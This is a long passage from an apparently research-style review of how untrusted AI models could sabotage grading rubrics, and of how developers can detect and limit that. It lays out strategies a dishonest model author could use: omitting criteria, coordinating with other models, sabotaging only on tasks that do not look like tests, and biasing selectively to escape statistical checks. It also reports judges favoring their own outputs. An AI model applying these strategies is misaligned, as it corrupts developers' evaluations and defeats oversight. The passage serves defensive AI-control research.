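The credit-and-blame gate failed on the rare flaw, an unanticipated omission that appeared in only one labeled report per system. The researchers hid each report's label while scoring it, to imitate grading a new output. When they scored the report with the omission, no other labeled report showed that the open-ended check had any effect, so the gate allowed the check to be deleted. When they kept all the labels for one system as a demonstration, the gate protected the check. The failure is therefore best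 explained by the lack of a labeled example of the flaw. A dishonest author would want to remove a criterion that catches a flaw missing from the labeled set, and the gate would not prevent it.

The researchers recommend at least two labeled examples of each rare flaw for each system. Random sampling is an expensive way to get them. If 2% of outputs have the flaw, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen outputs include at least two examples is

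$$1-0.98^n-n(0.02)(0.98)^{n-1}$$

which is only 16% for 36 outputs. It takes about 236 to reach 95%. Making flawed outputs on purpose is much cheaper, but somebody first has to think of the flaw.

Combining the two gates worked best, and the decisions were the same whichever of the three Claude models was the judge. The combined gate still failed in one series, where Sonnet had rewritten the open-ended check so heavily that the software matching old checks to new ones treated it as an addition, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%. On human-labeled conversation summaries, the combined gate recovered only about half of what self-review had lost, partly because the lessons from the labels were in clauses inside checks, which freezing whole checks does not fully protect.

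Gates also depend on a good starting rubric. In these experiments, people or labels had supplied the parts worth freezing. If an untrusted model writes the first draft and leaves out the warning sign, there is nothing to freeze, and comparing later versions with that draft only preserves the omission. The first draft therefore has to be tested on labeled outputs too.

### One output that is known to be correct

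The smallest labeled set is a single correct output. Chen and colleagues tried this with software tests, which act as a rubric for programs. Models wrote a set of tests for each of 164 programming problems, working only from its description. The researchers ran the tests on a reference solution and threw out any set that rejected it. They then measured how this filtering affected the tests' verdicts on other programs known to be correct.

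| Author of the tests | Correct programs rejected, all test sets | Correct programs rejected, surviving test sets | Share of test sets that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 1.4% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.4% | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.9% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

The probe works because most test sets contained a wrong expected answer or an invented requirement and rejected nearly every correct program, while the few that accepted the reference also accepted almost all the other correct programs. Old, small models wrote these tests, but newer ones had the same trouble when they wrote tests without reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.8's tests accepted 44% of correct programs, and GPT-5.1's accepted 36%.

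Many of the tests that would be thrown out could be repaired instead. Where a test expected a wrong answer, the researchers ran the reference solution to find the right one and corrected the test. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of usable test sets rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired sets still caught about 95% of wrong programs. The models had chosen good inputs to test but had miscalculated the results. They could not make such repairs alone. On a task of listing synonyms, Chen and colleagues had models produce ten lists and then use their own judgment to filter the combined candidates, and the results were no better overall than a single attempt.

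Some of the probe's success came from similarity between the programs. When the researchers tested the surviving sets from Qwen2.5-14B on correct programs by other developers' models, false rejection rose from 1.0% to 6.4%. For Mistral-7B's repaired tests, it rose from 5.9% to 16.1%. A rubric that accepts one correct answer may likewise reject another correct answer written differently, so it would help to test the rubric on several known-correct outputs from different sources.

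To detect sabotage by omission, the checker needs a flawed output that ought to fail. A known-correct output still passes when a criterion is missing, as the shortened checklists showed. A quarter of Mistral-7B's surviving test sets accepted every program, right or wrong. A known-correct output does expose demands that the task does not make, such as Opus's insistence on advice about fixes.

### Dropping criteria at random during training

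When a rubric supplies training rewards, the evaluated model has thousands of chances to find shortcuts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step. They always kept at least three criteria, and they scored all the answers to a prompt on the same criteria so that the scores stayed comparable.

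To see whether dropout helped, they graded the model's answers on outside benchmarks every 20 steps with both GPT-4o-mini, the cheap judge used in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger one. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical prompts reached 31.2% on the difficult part of HealthBench when graded by Claude and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

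Dropping about half the criteria did not raise the peak much, but it slowed the decline. Late in training, the average score from the stronger judge was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it on the medical benchmark, and 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it on a benchmark of research questions. Dropout rates between 30% and 50% gave most of the benefit. At 60%, the medical score was slightly worse than with no dropout, probably because too few criteria remained to represent a good answer.

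Near-duplicate criteria make randomly dropping criteria during training less effective. If a rubric lists completeness three times and each criterion is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped together in only one step out of eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which removes all three half the time. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout across two subjects and three model sizes. However, nearly every figure comes from a single training run, and in the one setting they ran twice, independent dropout scored higher in the earlier pair of runs. Grouping could be useful even without training, since it would show a reviewer which criteria repeat each other.

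Dropout cannot restore a criterion that the author never wrote. Suppose each criterion stays in with probability $1-f$. If $G$ is output A's lead over output B under the full rubric, before dividing by the total weight, its expected lead under dropout is

$$E[G_{\text{dropout}}]=(1-f)\,G$$

In the fever example, omitting the warning-sign criterion put A two points behind. Dropping half the remaining criteria leaves A one point behind on average, so training still favors the answer without the warning. No subset of the criteria can reward something the full list omits. Dropping criteria may still give some indirect protection, because a model that relies less on shortcuts seems to keep more of its general quality, and the outside benchmarks had their own criteria. But this protection depends on the missing quality surviving without being rewarded, and a sabotaged rubric could favor outputs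 that lack it.

### Who chooses and holds the labeled outputs

Passing a test on labeled outputs does not prove that a rubric is free of sabotage, because edits that preserve its agreement with a validation set can still shift its verdicts elsewhere. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that such edits can also read well to people, and that extra judges and validation sources reduce the shift without reliably removing it. The labeled outputs should therefore cover the kinds of task people will use the rubric for.

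If the rubric's author is untrusted, someone else has to choose and label the test outputs and keep some of them secret. Showing labels to an honest author helps a lot, as the improvement in Opus's draft shows, but a dishonest author could use them to write a rubric that grades those outputs correctly and others incorrectly. One set can be shown to the author and another kept secret for testing. Each test result the author learns reveals a little about the secret set, so it needs new outputs from time to time.

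Labeling becomes harder when the author knows more than the labelers. If a rubric fails an answer that the labelers passed, the author may have made a mistake, acted in bad faith, or known of a danger that the labelers missed, and the label alone can't distinguish these cases. When Opus removed the tolerance for minor slips, its stated reason was that a misquoted number is unfaithful even in a minor detail. That view is defensible, but the annotators had applied a different standard. Requiring the rubric to match the labels in such a case preserves the labelers' standard, including their errors.

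Someone less capable than the rubric's author can still label some outputs correctly. A person who inserts an error into a correct output knows it is there, even if they could never have found it themselves. Asgari and colleagues got their labels this way. Other labels come from outcomes, such as whether a program runs or a forecast comes true. An expert can also take a week to label an output that a judge must grade in seconds. Planting errors is the easiest method, but it covers only the flaws somebody thought to plant, so it makes sense to add real failures, for example from complaints and past incidents.

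Labeling only the outputs on which two graders disagree can save money and is enough to compare their accuracy, but it doesn't show how accurate either one is. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), a study of how to choose between AI reviewers using as few verified answers as possible, gives an example. Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing answers about 48 reports forecasting electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods gave different answers on five reports, and checking those five proved that they were equally accurate overall, since matching answers are either both right or both wrong. Checking all 48 showed that each method was right on only eight.

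Someone comparing an untrusted author's rubric with another could make the same mistake. Labels on the disputed outputs show which rubric is better, but if both lack the warning sign, both will pass the answer that omits it, and nobody will check that answer. Part of the labeling budget should go to outputs on which the rubrics agree, especially those that both pass.

When nobody can supply reliable labels for a task, a checker can still count how often each criterion fails unlabeled outputs. Asgari and colleagues found that a check that fails nearly everything almost always demands something the task does not require. This method cannot find omissions, because a missing criterion has no failure rate. The developer can limit the rubric to parts of the task that someone is able to verify, or wait for outcomes to provide the labels. Otherwise the scores reflect the untrusted author's opinion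 of the outputs, even if a trustworthy judge applies the rubric without error.

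## Using several authors instead of one

A second author writing a rubric for the same task may include a criterion that the first left out. Suppose the first author's rubric for the question about a child's fever has no criterion for the warning sign, but a rival's rubric does. A judge that would never have thought of warning signs can now check a medical guideline to see whether good advice about fever must include one.

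One honest author among several could be enough, because only one has to name the criterion. This fails if all the authors miss the same criterion, or if whoever merges the rubrics discards criteria that only one author proposed.

### How often all the authors miss the same criterion

Suppose each of three authors misses a needed criterion half the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 12.5% of cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Independence is unlikely, though, because some criteria are harder to think of than others.

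A beta-binomial model allows for this. It gives each criterion its own miss rate, which is the same for every author and varies from criterion to criterion. Each author still misses half of all criteria on average, but the misses pile up on the hard ones. If $p$ is the average miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between two authors' misses, the probability that all $k$ authors miss a criterion is

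$$P(\text{all miss})=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{p(1-\rho)+i\rho}{(1-\rho)+i\rho}$$

With $p$ and $\rho$ both at 0.5, the probability that all three authors miss the criterion is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6, or about 31%. The first author misses it half the time. When the first misses it, the second also does 75% of the time, and when both miss it, the third does about 83% of the time.

| Correlation between authors' misses | 3 authors | 5 authors | 10 authors |
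|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 25% | 18% |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten authors still miss more than three independent ones would. Finding authors who think differently therefore helps more than adding similar ones.

### Three ways to merge rubrics

The simplest way to merge rubrics is to keep every criterion that any author proposed. Another is to keep only the criteria that most authors proposed. A third is to accept the criteria that every author proposed and have a trusted judge rule on each of the others. The table compares these rules for three honest authors. The comparison assumes that each author misses a needed criterion half the time and proposes a particular harmful criterion 20% of the time, and that the judge's rulings are right 90% of the time.

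| Merging rule | Needed criterion missing, independent authors | Needed criterion missing, correlation 0.5 | Harmful criterion included, independent authors | Harmful criterion included, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One author, no merging | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Keep everything | 12.5% | 31% | 49% | 33% |
| Keep what at least two propose | 50% | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Trusted judge rules on differences | 20% | 35% | 6% | 11% |

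In this example, majority voting filters out harmful additions but doesn't reduce omissions, because it discards any needed criterion that only one author thought of. The judge handles both problems well, although the 90% is an assumption. A judge that guessed would leave out a needed criterion half the time, just as a single author does.

Majority voting looks worse still if one of the three authors is a saboteur who withholds the needed criterion. Both honest authors must then name it, and if they are independent, it is missing 75% of the time, which is worse than relying on one honest author. It is missing 25% of the time if the merger keeps everything and about 33% with the judge. A saboteur who tries to add a harmful criterion always succeeds if the merger keeps everything, 36% of the time with majority voting, and 14% with the judge. A criterion written to look reasonable would probably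 get past the judge more often.

Keeping every author's criteria is especially risky if an output must pass all of them. If three authors each contribute ten different checks, and each check independently fails 5% of correct outputs, the merged rubric passes $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%, of correct outputs, compared with about 60% for one author's ten checks. With a weighted sum, a wrongly failed check only lowers the score, but a criterion that several authors wrote in different words is counted several times.

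Removing those repeats takes judgment, and whoever does it gains influence over the rubric. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drew criteria from several frontier models and had a model condense them into one rubric, merging repeats and resolving conflicts. If that model is untrusted, it can drop the criterion that a rival supplied, which defeats the purpose of using several authors. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deleted only criteria with identical wording, partly because a model that merges similar ones could introduce its own bias. The paper also argues that repetition is a sign of importance. That may be true with honest authors, but a saboteur could easily raise a criterion's weight by repeating it in different words.

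*The Coverage Selection Gap* provides some evidence that favoring repeated criteria can lose a lot of useful material. Its system used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to build a large pool of candidate criteria for reviewing documents in company takeovers. On four test tasks, the pool covered 87.6% of the criteria that senior professionals had written. The system then ranked the candidates by how closely each resembled its five nearest neighbors in the pool, which favors repeated ideas. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of the professionals' criteria, although a different 60 from the same pool would have covered the full 87.6%. The ranking was not a vote among authors, because one model generated all the candidates, and the same model decided which criteria matched. Still, merging several authors' rubrics by favoring repeated criteria will probably lose many of the criteria that only one author finds.

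### More drafts from the same model

Asking one model for more drafts is the easiest way to get more authors, but it seems to achieve very little. Zhang and colleagues tried it on RubricBench, their collection of hard response pairs. GPT-4o-mini chose the better response 48.0% of the time when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Asking the models to refine their rubrics repeatedly did not help either. Adding human criteria did help, so the judges could use more criteria when the criteria were good.

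Tkachenko and colleagues got a similar result when they had GPT-5.1 write five drafts of a rubric, chose the best one and filled its gaps from the other four. The rubric grew from about 21 criteria to 24, but the average correlation between its rankings and those of expert rubrics barely changed, going from 0.364 to 0.362.

An experiment in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* suggests the opposite. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on image preferences rose from 69.8% with one candidate rubric per training pair to 74.4% with 20. The results may differ because people had already marked the better image in each training pair, and the system discarded rubrics that failed to pick it. Sampling is more useful when something outside the model separates good rubrics from bad ones.

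Changing what the model looks for also helps. Fu, Yang and colleagues had one model write criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In one example, the request was to analyze the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric from a single generic prompt required the answer to cover them all, while the five-role rubric required the answer to admit that this was impractical and set a narrower scope.

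They tested whether the benefit came simply from having more criteria, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small and old model:

| Source of the rubric | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best single role (educator) | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| Generic prompt, repeated five times | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five different roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, searching the documents in a new way, such as clause by clause or by following one company through every file, raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same way added at most 1.5 points.

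Having one model write in five roles is an easy way to reduce oversights. It provides almost no protection against sabotage, because a model that deliberately omits a criterion can do so in all five roles.

### Authors from different developers

Models from different developers might be more independent of each other, but Li and colleagues found only small gains when they added a multi-model step to their system. They trained Qwen3-14B on rubrics from successive versions of the system, and adding this step raised the trained model's score on HealthBench from 63.8 to 65.0 and on another medical test from 74.1 to 75.6. Without a comparison against extra drafts from one model, it is hard to say how much of the gains came from using different models.

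Other evidence suggests the gains might be small because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Mistakes were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get three that miss the same things.

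Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The effective number of independent votes among $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

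Kohli found an average correlation of $\bar{\phi} = 0.39$ between the nine judges' errors, so together they counted for about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above $1/\bar{\phi}$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

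*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten open models choosing between pairs of responses, so the ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In the beta-binomial model, if three authors each miss half the needed criteria, all three would miss any given needed criterion about 27% of the time at Kohli's correlation and 20% of the time at 0.21.

These figures are only illustrations, because thinking of a criterion is a different task from judging an item. The study closest to rubrics, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), is also about judges. It compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without explanations. Rao and Callison-Burch took the wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident and gave the same criteria and outputs to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.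 The three models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Combining several judges' verdicts did no better than using the best judge.

Some of those shared errors may not have been errors. Most were on items where the human raters had disagreed with one another, and the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. That would still be a problem for someone choosing rubric authors, because several models could all omit the same unwritten convention.

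Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to one specification and a system takes the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the method by running 27 programs, which students at two universities had written without collaborating, on a million test cases each. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed, but two or more failed on the same test case 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent.

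In a follow-up, *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs. Rubric authors could also miss the same criterion for the same reason or for different reasons. One might not know that a warning sign matters, while another might think it too obvious to list.

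The experiment refuted independence, but extra versions can still help. At a correlation of 0.5, using three authors instead of one reduces the chance of missing a criterion from 50% to 31%, provided that the merged rubric keeps the criteria each author finds.

### Shared blind spots and coordination

All of these correlations come from models making honest mistakes. Untrusted authors might also coordinate to leave out the same criterion on purpose, and the correlation between honest mistakes does not limit how often they could do this.

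Suppose three authors whose misses correlate at 0.5 agree to omit 5% of the needed criteria and otherwise behave honestly. The share that all three miss rises from 31% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.31, or about 35%. Someone measuring the overlap in their misses would hardly notice the change, even though the authors have complete control over the criteria they care about. A shared blind spot should show up whenever a test covers it, but coordinating authors could include the criterion on tasks that look like tests and omit it elsewhere.

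Rubric authors can coordinate without exchanging messages. Two copies of one model with the same goal and task could each work out which omission would help most and reach the same answer. Models from different developers would need compatible goals and some way of settling on the same omission, which seems harder. Choosing authors from different developers is therefore worthwhile even if it does little to catch criteria they miss unintentionally. It also makes sense to hide the authors' drafts and identities from one another.

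If the authors do coordinate, their rubrics all make the same omission, and the trusted judge has no disagreement to resolve. As with labeling, experts should therefore spend some of their time on tasks where all the authors agreed.

### A trusted weak author and an untrusted strong one

A developer can reduce this risk by making one of the authors a trusted model. The trusted model writes a rubric first, and the untrusted model then proposes additions but cannot delete or reword anything. Suppose the trusted author misses 60% of the needed criteria and the stronger, untrusted author misses 20%. The merged rubric lacks 12% of the needed criteria if both authors are honest and their omissions are independent, but 60% if the stronger author withholds everything useful.

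Adding the stronger author never leaves more omissions than using the trusted author alone, but any improvement depends on the stronger author's honesty. The stronger author can often predict which criteria the weaker one will miss, and can withhold just those. The developer should at least not show it the trusted draft before it writes its own, since it could then see exactly which omissions would succeed.

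Harmful additions are easier to limit if the rubric uses a weighted sum. Let $G_T$ be output A's lead over output B on the trusted author's criteria, and let $W_S$ be the total weight of the stronger author's additions, all of them positive. The additions can move the gap by at most $W_S$, so A stays ahead whenever

$$G_T > W_S$$

If the developer caps the added criteria at 2 points in total, those criteria cannot reverse a 3-point lead. The cap also prevents an honest author from giving a vital new criterion the weight it deserves, so an expert should be able to confirm such a criterion and exempt it from the cap. No similar cap works for a rubric that requires an output to pass every check, because a single added check can fail any output.

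*Auto-Rubric as Reward* tested different rubric authors, which gives an idea of how much is lost by using a weaker one. Rubrics from the small Qwen3-VL-8B improved the judge's agreement with people about half as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro's own rubrics did, and GPT-5's improved it about three quarters as much. That is encouraging, but the rubric authors learned from pairs that people had labeled, and the judge was a strong model with a good sense of image quality, so the loss could be much larger with a weak judge.

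### Rewarding authors for exposing gaps

A developer can ask the rival to attack the first rubric, rather than relying on the rival's own draft to contain the missing criterion. A good attack produces an output that satisfies every criterion but is still bad. The judge can then check that example, which is easier than assessing whether a list of criteria is complete.

Tkachenko and colleagues built two steps of this kind into their system. In one, a model writes deliberately poor responses that the current rubric might overlook. In the other, it writes a response meant to satisfy the whole rubric. A reviewing model sees the task and a response, but not the rubric, and lists what is wrong or missing. The system turns any problem that the rubric does not cover into a new criterion. These steps raised the average correlation with the rankings from expert rubrics from 0.362 to 0.395, and removing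 misleading criteria raised it to 0.408. Borrowing criteria from the model's other drafts had not helped, so the two steps seem to have found gaps that borrowing missed. The improvement is modest, though, and nobody had deliberately hidden the gaps.

A developer could also train authors to do this by rewarding them for each accepted criterion that a rival left out. The obvious danger is padding. Suppose an author earns 1 point when the trusted judge accepts its criterion and loses $c$ points when the judge rejects it. If the judge wrongly accepts padding with probability $f$, padding pays on average whenever

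$$f>(1-f)\,c$$

If the judge accepts 10% of padding, a penalty above 0.11 points is enough to deter padding. If it accepts 30%, the penalty must exceed 0.43 points, and an author may then not risk proposing a sound but unusual criterion.

Peer prediction rewards honest reports when nobody can check the answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) pays each reviewer according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's. It shows that honesty can be an equilibrium, where no reviewer gains by lying if the others are honest. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) rewards agreement on the same task and subtracts the agreement expected across different tasks.

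A simplified version of their scoring rule shows how this might work for rubrics. If a peer lists "is clear" for 90% of fever questions and 90% of tasks overall, an author who also lists it for the fever question scores 0.9 − 0.9, or 0. If the peer lists the warning sign for half of all fever questions but only 2% of tasks overall, listing it scores 0.5 − 0.02, or 0.48. The rule therefore favors specific criteria over generic ones. But a criterion that the peer never lists also scores 0, even if it is correct, and finding such criteria is the main reason to have a rival. Peer prediction is better suited to a later step, when somebody has already named the warning sign and several models can say separately whether the task requires it.

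Rewarding authors for matching each other also fails if they coordinate. Two authors could agree to require a citation whenever the question has an even number of words. They would match every time on those questions, and with a baseline of about 0.5 they would earn roughly 0.5 for each match, as much as two authors who knew about fevers. Rewards for exposing a rival's gaps are somewhat harder to exploit this way, because each author gives up points by staying silent. But an author that cares more about which model wins than about its own reward may stay silent anyway.

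## What models have been seen to do: honest errors, favoritism and misconduct

As of December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a model deliberately skewing a rubric. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because hardly anyone could have noticed. Studies of rubric quality count missing criteria but don't examine why an author left them out, and a deliberate omission looks the same as an honest one.

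To recognize sabotage, a checker first needs to know how often honest rubrics have the same faults.

### Faults in ordinary rubrics

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, identified eight ways in which rubrics fail. Three experts independently criticized 85 rubrics from five collections, two by people and three by models, and revised their categories over four rounds until new rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault. They then compared how common each fault was:

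| Fault | Meaning | Human rubrics | Model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words like "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one criterion | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a fact check without supplying the answer or a way to find it | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong goal, or demands something the task does not | 63.2% | 20.0% |
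| Missing criteria | Has no criterion for something the task requires | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Redundant | Scores the same quality more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad outputs nearly the same score | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | Gives a padded, poor output top marks | 0.0% | 13.3% |

The fever rubric that omits the warning sign is missing a criterion, and the version that lists completeness three times is redundant. Both faults are common in rubrics that nobody has tampered with. Suppose that one model-written rubric in 100 were sabotaged by omission and that 36.7% of the others lacked a criterion by mistake. An omission found by a reviewer would then have less than a 3% chance of being sabotage.

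The real rate of honest omissions is probably higher, because Qi and colleagues counted only missing requirements that the prompt implied. A parent asking about a fever doesn't ask for warning signs, for example, so a rubric that omitted them might not be counted. The samples were also small (the percentages fit counts out of 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics), so the difference in missing criteria could easily be due to chance. The differences in subjective and misaligned criteria are too large to be easily explained by chance.

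Automatic detection was weak for the faults that matter most here. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the list of faults and asked it to classify 50 rubrics. It correctly identified no hackable rubrics and scored an F1 of 0.686 on missing criteria. If about 40% of the rubrics lacked a criterion, flagging every rubric would have scored 0.57.

A later version of *RIFT* adds a ninth fault, miscalibrated weighting, and tests detection by planting one flaw at a time in expert-written rubrics. The researchers took 17 measurements of each damaged rubric, and a simple classifier used them to identify the planted flaw 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked directly and 12.5% for guessing. But when the researchers moved weight away from essential criteria without changing the wording, 16 of the 17 measurements did not change. Weights set in good faith are often poor too. The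 researchers could compare weights with a panel's judgments of necessity in 48 human rubrics, and in 10 of these, criteria that the panel considered less necessary tended to carry more weight.

Agreement among judges doesn't show that a rubric is sound. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of producing general-purpose rubrics and found none that was at once reliable, good at predicting human preferences and hard to exploit. Before the rubrics were repaired, 46.4% of the responses a model wrote to exploit a criterion got high scores while violating the criterion's intent. The repairs lowered the rate to 36.0% but barely changed agreement between judges.

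### Judges that favor their own outputs

A model might also favor its own outputs without planning to. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 12 models that both produced and judged outputs on three benchmarks. A program could check every criterion in IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and in LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems. For HealthBench, the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference.

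Each judge's favoritism ratio is the rate at which it wrongly passed criteria that its own outputs had failed, divided by the same rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favoritism, and a ratio of 2 means the judge wrongly passed its own failures twice as often.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
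| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks because it compares two small error rates. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Part of the ratio may also arise because a strong model's mistakes are hard to spot. When the researchers compared only outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and 0 in the easiest one. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

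On HealthBench, GPT-5 inflated its own score by about 4 points out of 100, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models. The favoritism was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, which is worrying for a criterion like the fever warning sign. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

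Later studies disagree about how much a rubric helps. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers and placed their own 1.22 positions too high with a five-criterion rubric and 1.26 without one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports no such bias under detailed rubrics. In its test, GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. The test had only one model per family, so a real difference in quality could have hidden some favoritism. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models strongly prefer text written by models, but detected no extra preference for their own. If rubric authors share that general preference, using rival authors would not remove it.

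### Do rubrics favor their authors?

Pombal and colleagues measured judges that applied criteria supplied by people or programs, so the results don't show whether a model would write criteria that suit its own outputs. No published study seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would have several models write rubrics for the same tasks, have neutral judges apply them, and check whether each model scored better under its own rubric than under the others'.

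*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) does test rubric authors, but for a different weakness. Its questions can't be answered from the available evidence, so an honest answer has to say so. One model tries to write a dishonest answer that scores higher than the honest one under the rubric, and a separate check determines whether that answer is dishonest.

The closest evidence on favoritism comes from models that write test questions. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara and then translate one another's passages into English. When an independent scoring program ranked the translations, each model placed 0.09 to 0.24 positions better on its own passages than on the others'. When the model that wrote the passages also judged the translations, its advantage grew to between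 0.26 and 0.55 positions, and every model came first in its own ranking. The researchers trace part of this advantage to style, because each model repeated its own patterns, even when the prompt asked for variety, and then translated those patterns more easily.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found another cause that seems more relevant to rubrics, which is wrong answers in the answer key. A model that writes a wrong answer into the key gets credit for giving the same answer on the test. The researchers had seven models write questions and answer keys, and divided each model's score by the average of all seven, so that 1 is average. Models scored higher on their own tests than on human-written ones, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The researchers then estimated separately the effects of question choice, question style and wrong answers in the key.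 Wrong answers accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

A rubric author could favor itself in the same way without intending to. If it doesn't know that a certain symptom calls for urgent care, it will leave the symptom out of both its rubric and its own answers, and the rubric won't penalize the omission. The analogy has limits, because a rubric doesn't choose the questions, and some of the effect in translation depended on languages that the models wrote poorly.

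Training could also produce favoritism even in a model with no hidden goal. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes a model that earns some of its reward by satisfying a rubric it wrote itself, and warns of a risk that the model could learn to write a few trivial criteria that are easy to meet. The system tries to counter this risk by also rewarding the model for satisfying a reference rubric.

### When many omissions favor the same model

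A single omission is almost no evidence about intent, but if an author's rubrics have hundreds of omissions, a checker can test whether they tend to help the same model. An omission favors model M if M's output fails the missing criterion and a rival's output meets it. The checker leaves out omissions where both outputs meet the criterion or both fail it.

If honest omissions favor M half the time, the number needed to detect a true rate of $p$ is approximately

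$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting a surplus in either direction, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real bias at 80%. For a rate of 60%, the formula gives 194 omissions. The checker would conclude that the bias was real if about 111 or more of them favored M.

| Share of omissions that favor M | Omissions needed |
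|---|---|
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52.5% | 3,138 |

The last row shows how a selective saboteur could escape the test. If the author chose only 5% of its omissions to help M and the rest favored M half the time, 52.5% of all omissions would favor M. Detecting that bias would take more than 3,000 omissions that separate the two models, which is unrealistic for most developers. The few deliberate omissions might also be the most damaging.

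The test also assumes that the omissions are independent. An author that doesn't know one warning sign may omit it from 50 fever rubrics, and those omissions are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. If omissions come in groups of five similar tasks, and their directions within a group correlate at 0.5, the checker needs three times as many omissions, or 582.

The 50% baseline is a bigger problem. If M's outputs meet each required criterion 70% of the time and the rival's meet it 80% of the time, independently, then M alone fails a criterion in 24% of cases and the rival alone fails it in 14%. An honest author that omitted criteria at random would therefore favor M in 24 of every 38 cases where only one of the two fails the omitted criterion, or 63%, because M is weaker. A checker who expected 50% would probably accuse that author of bias.

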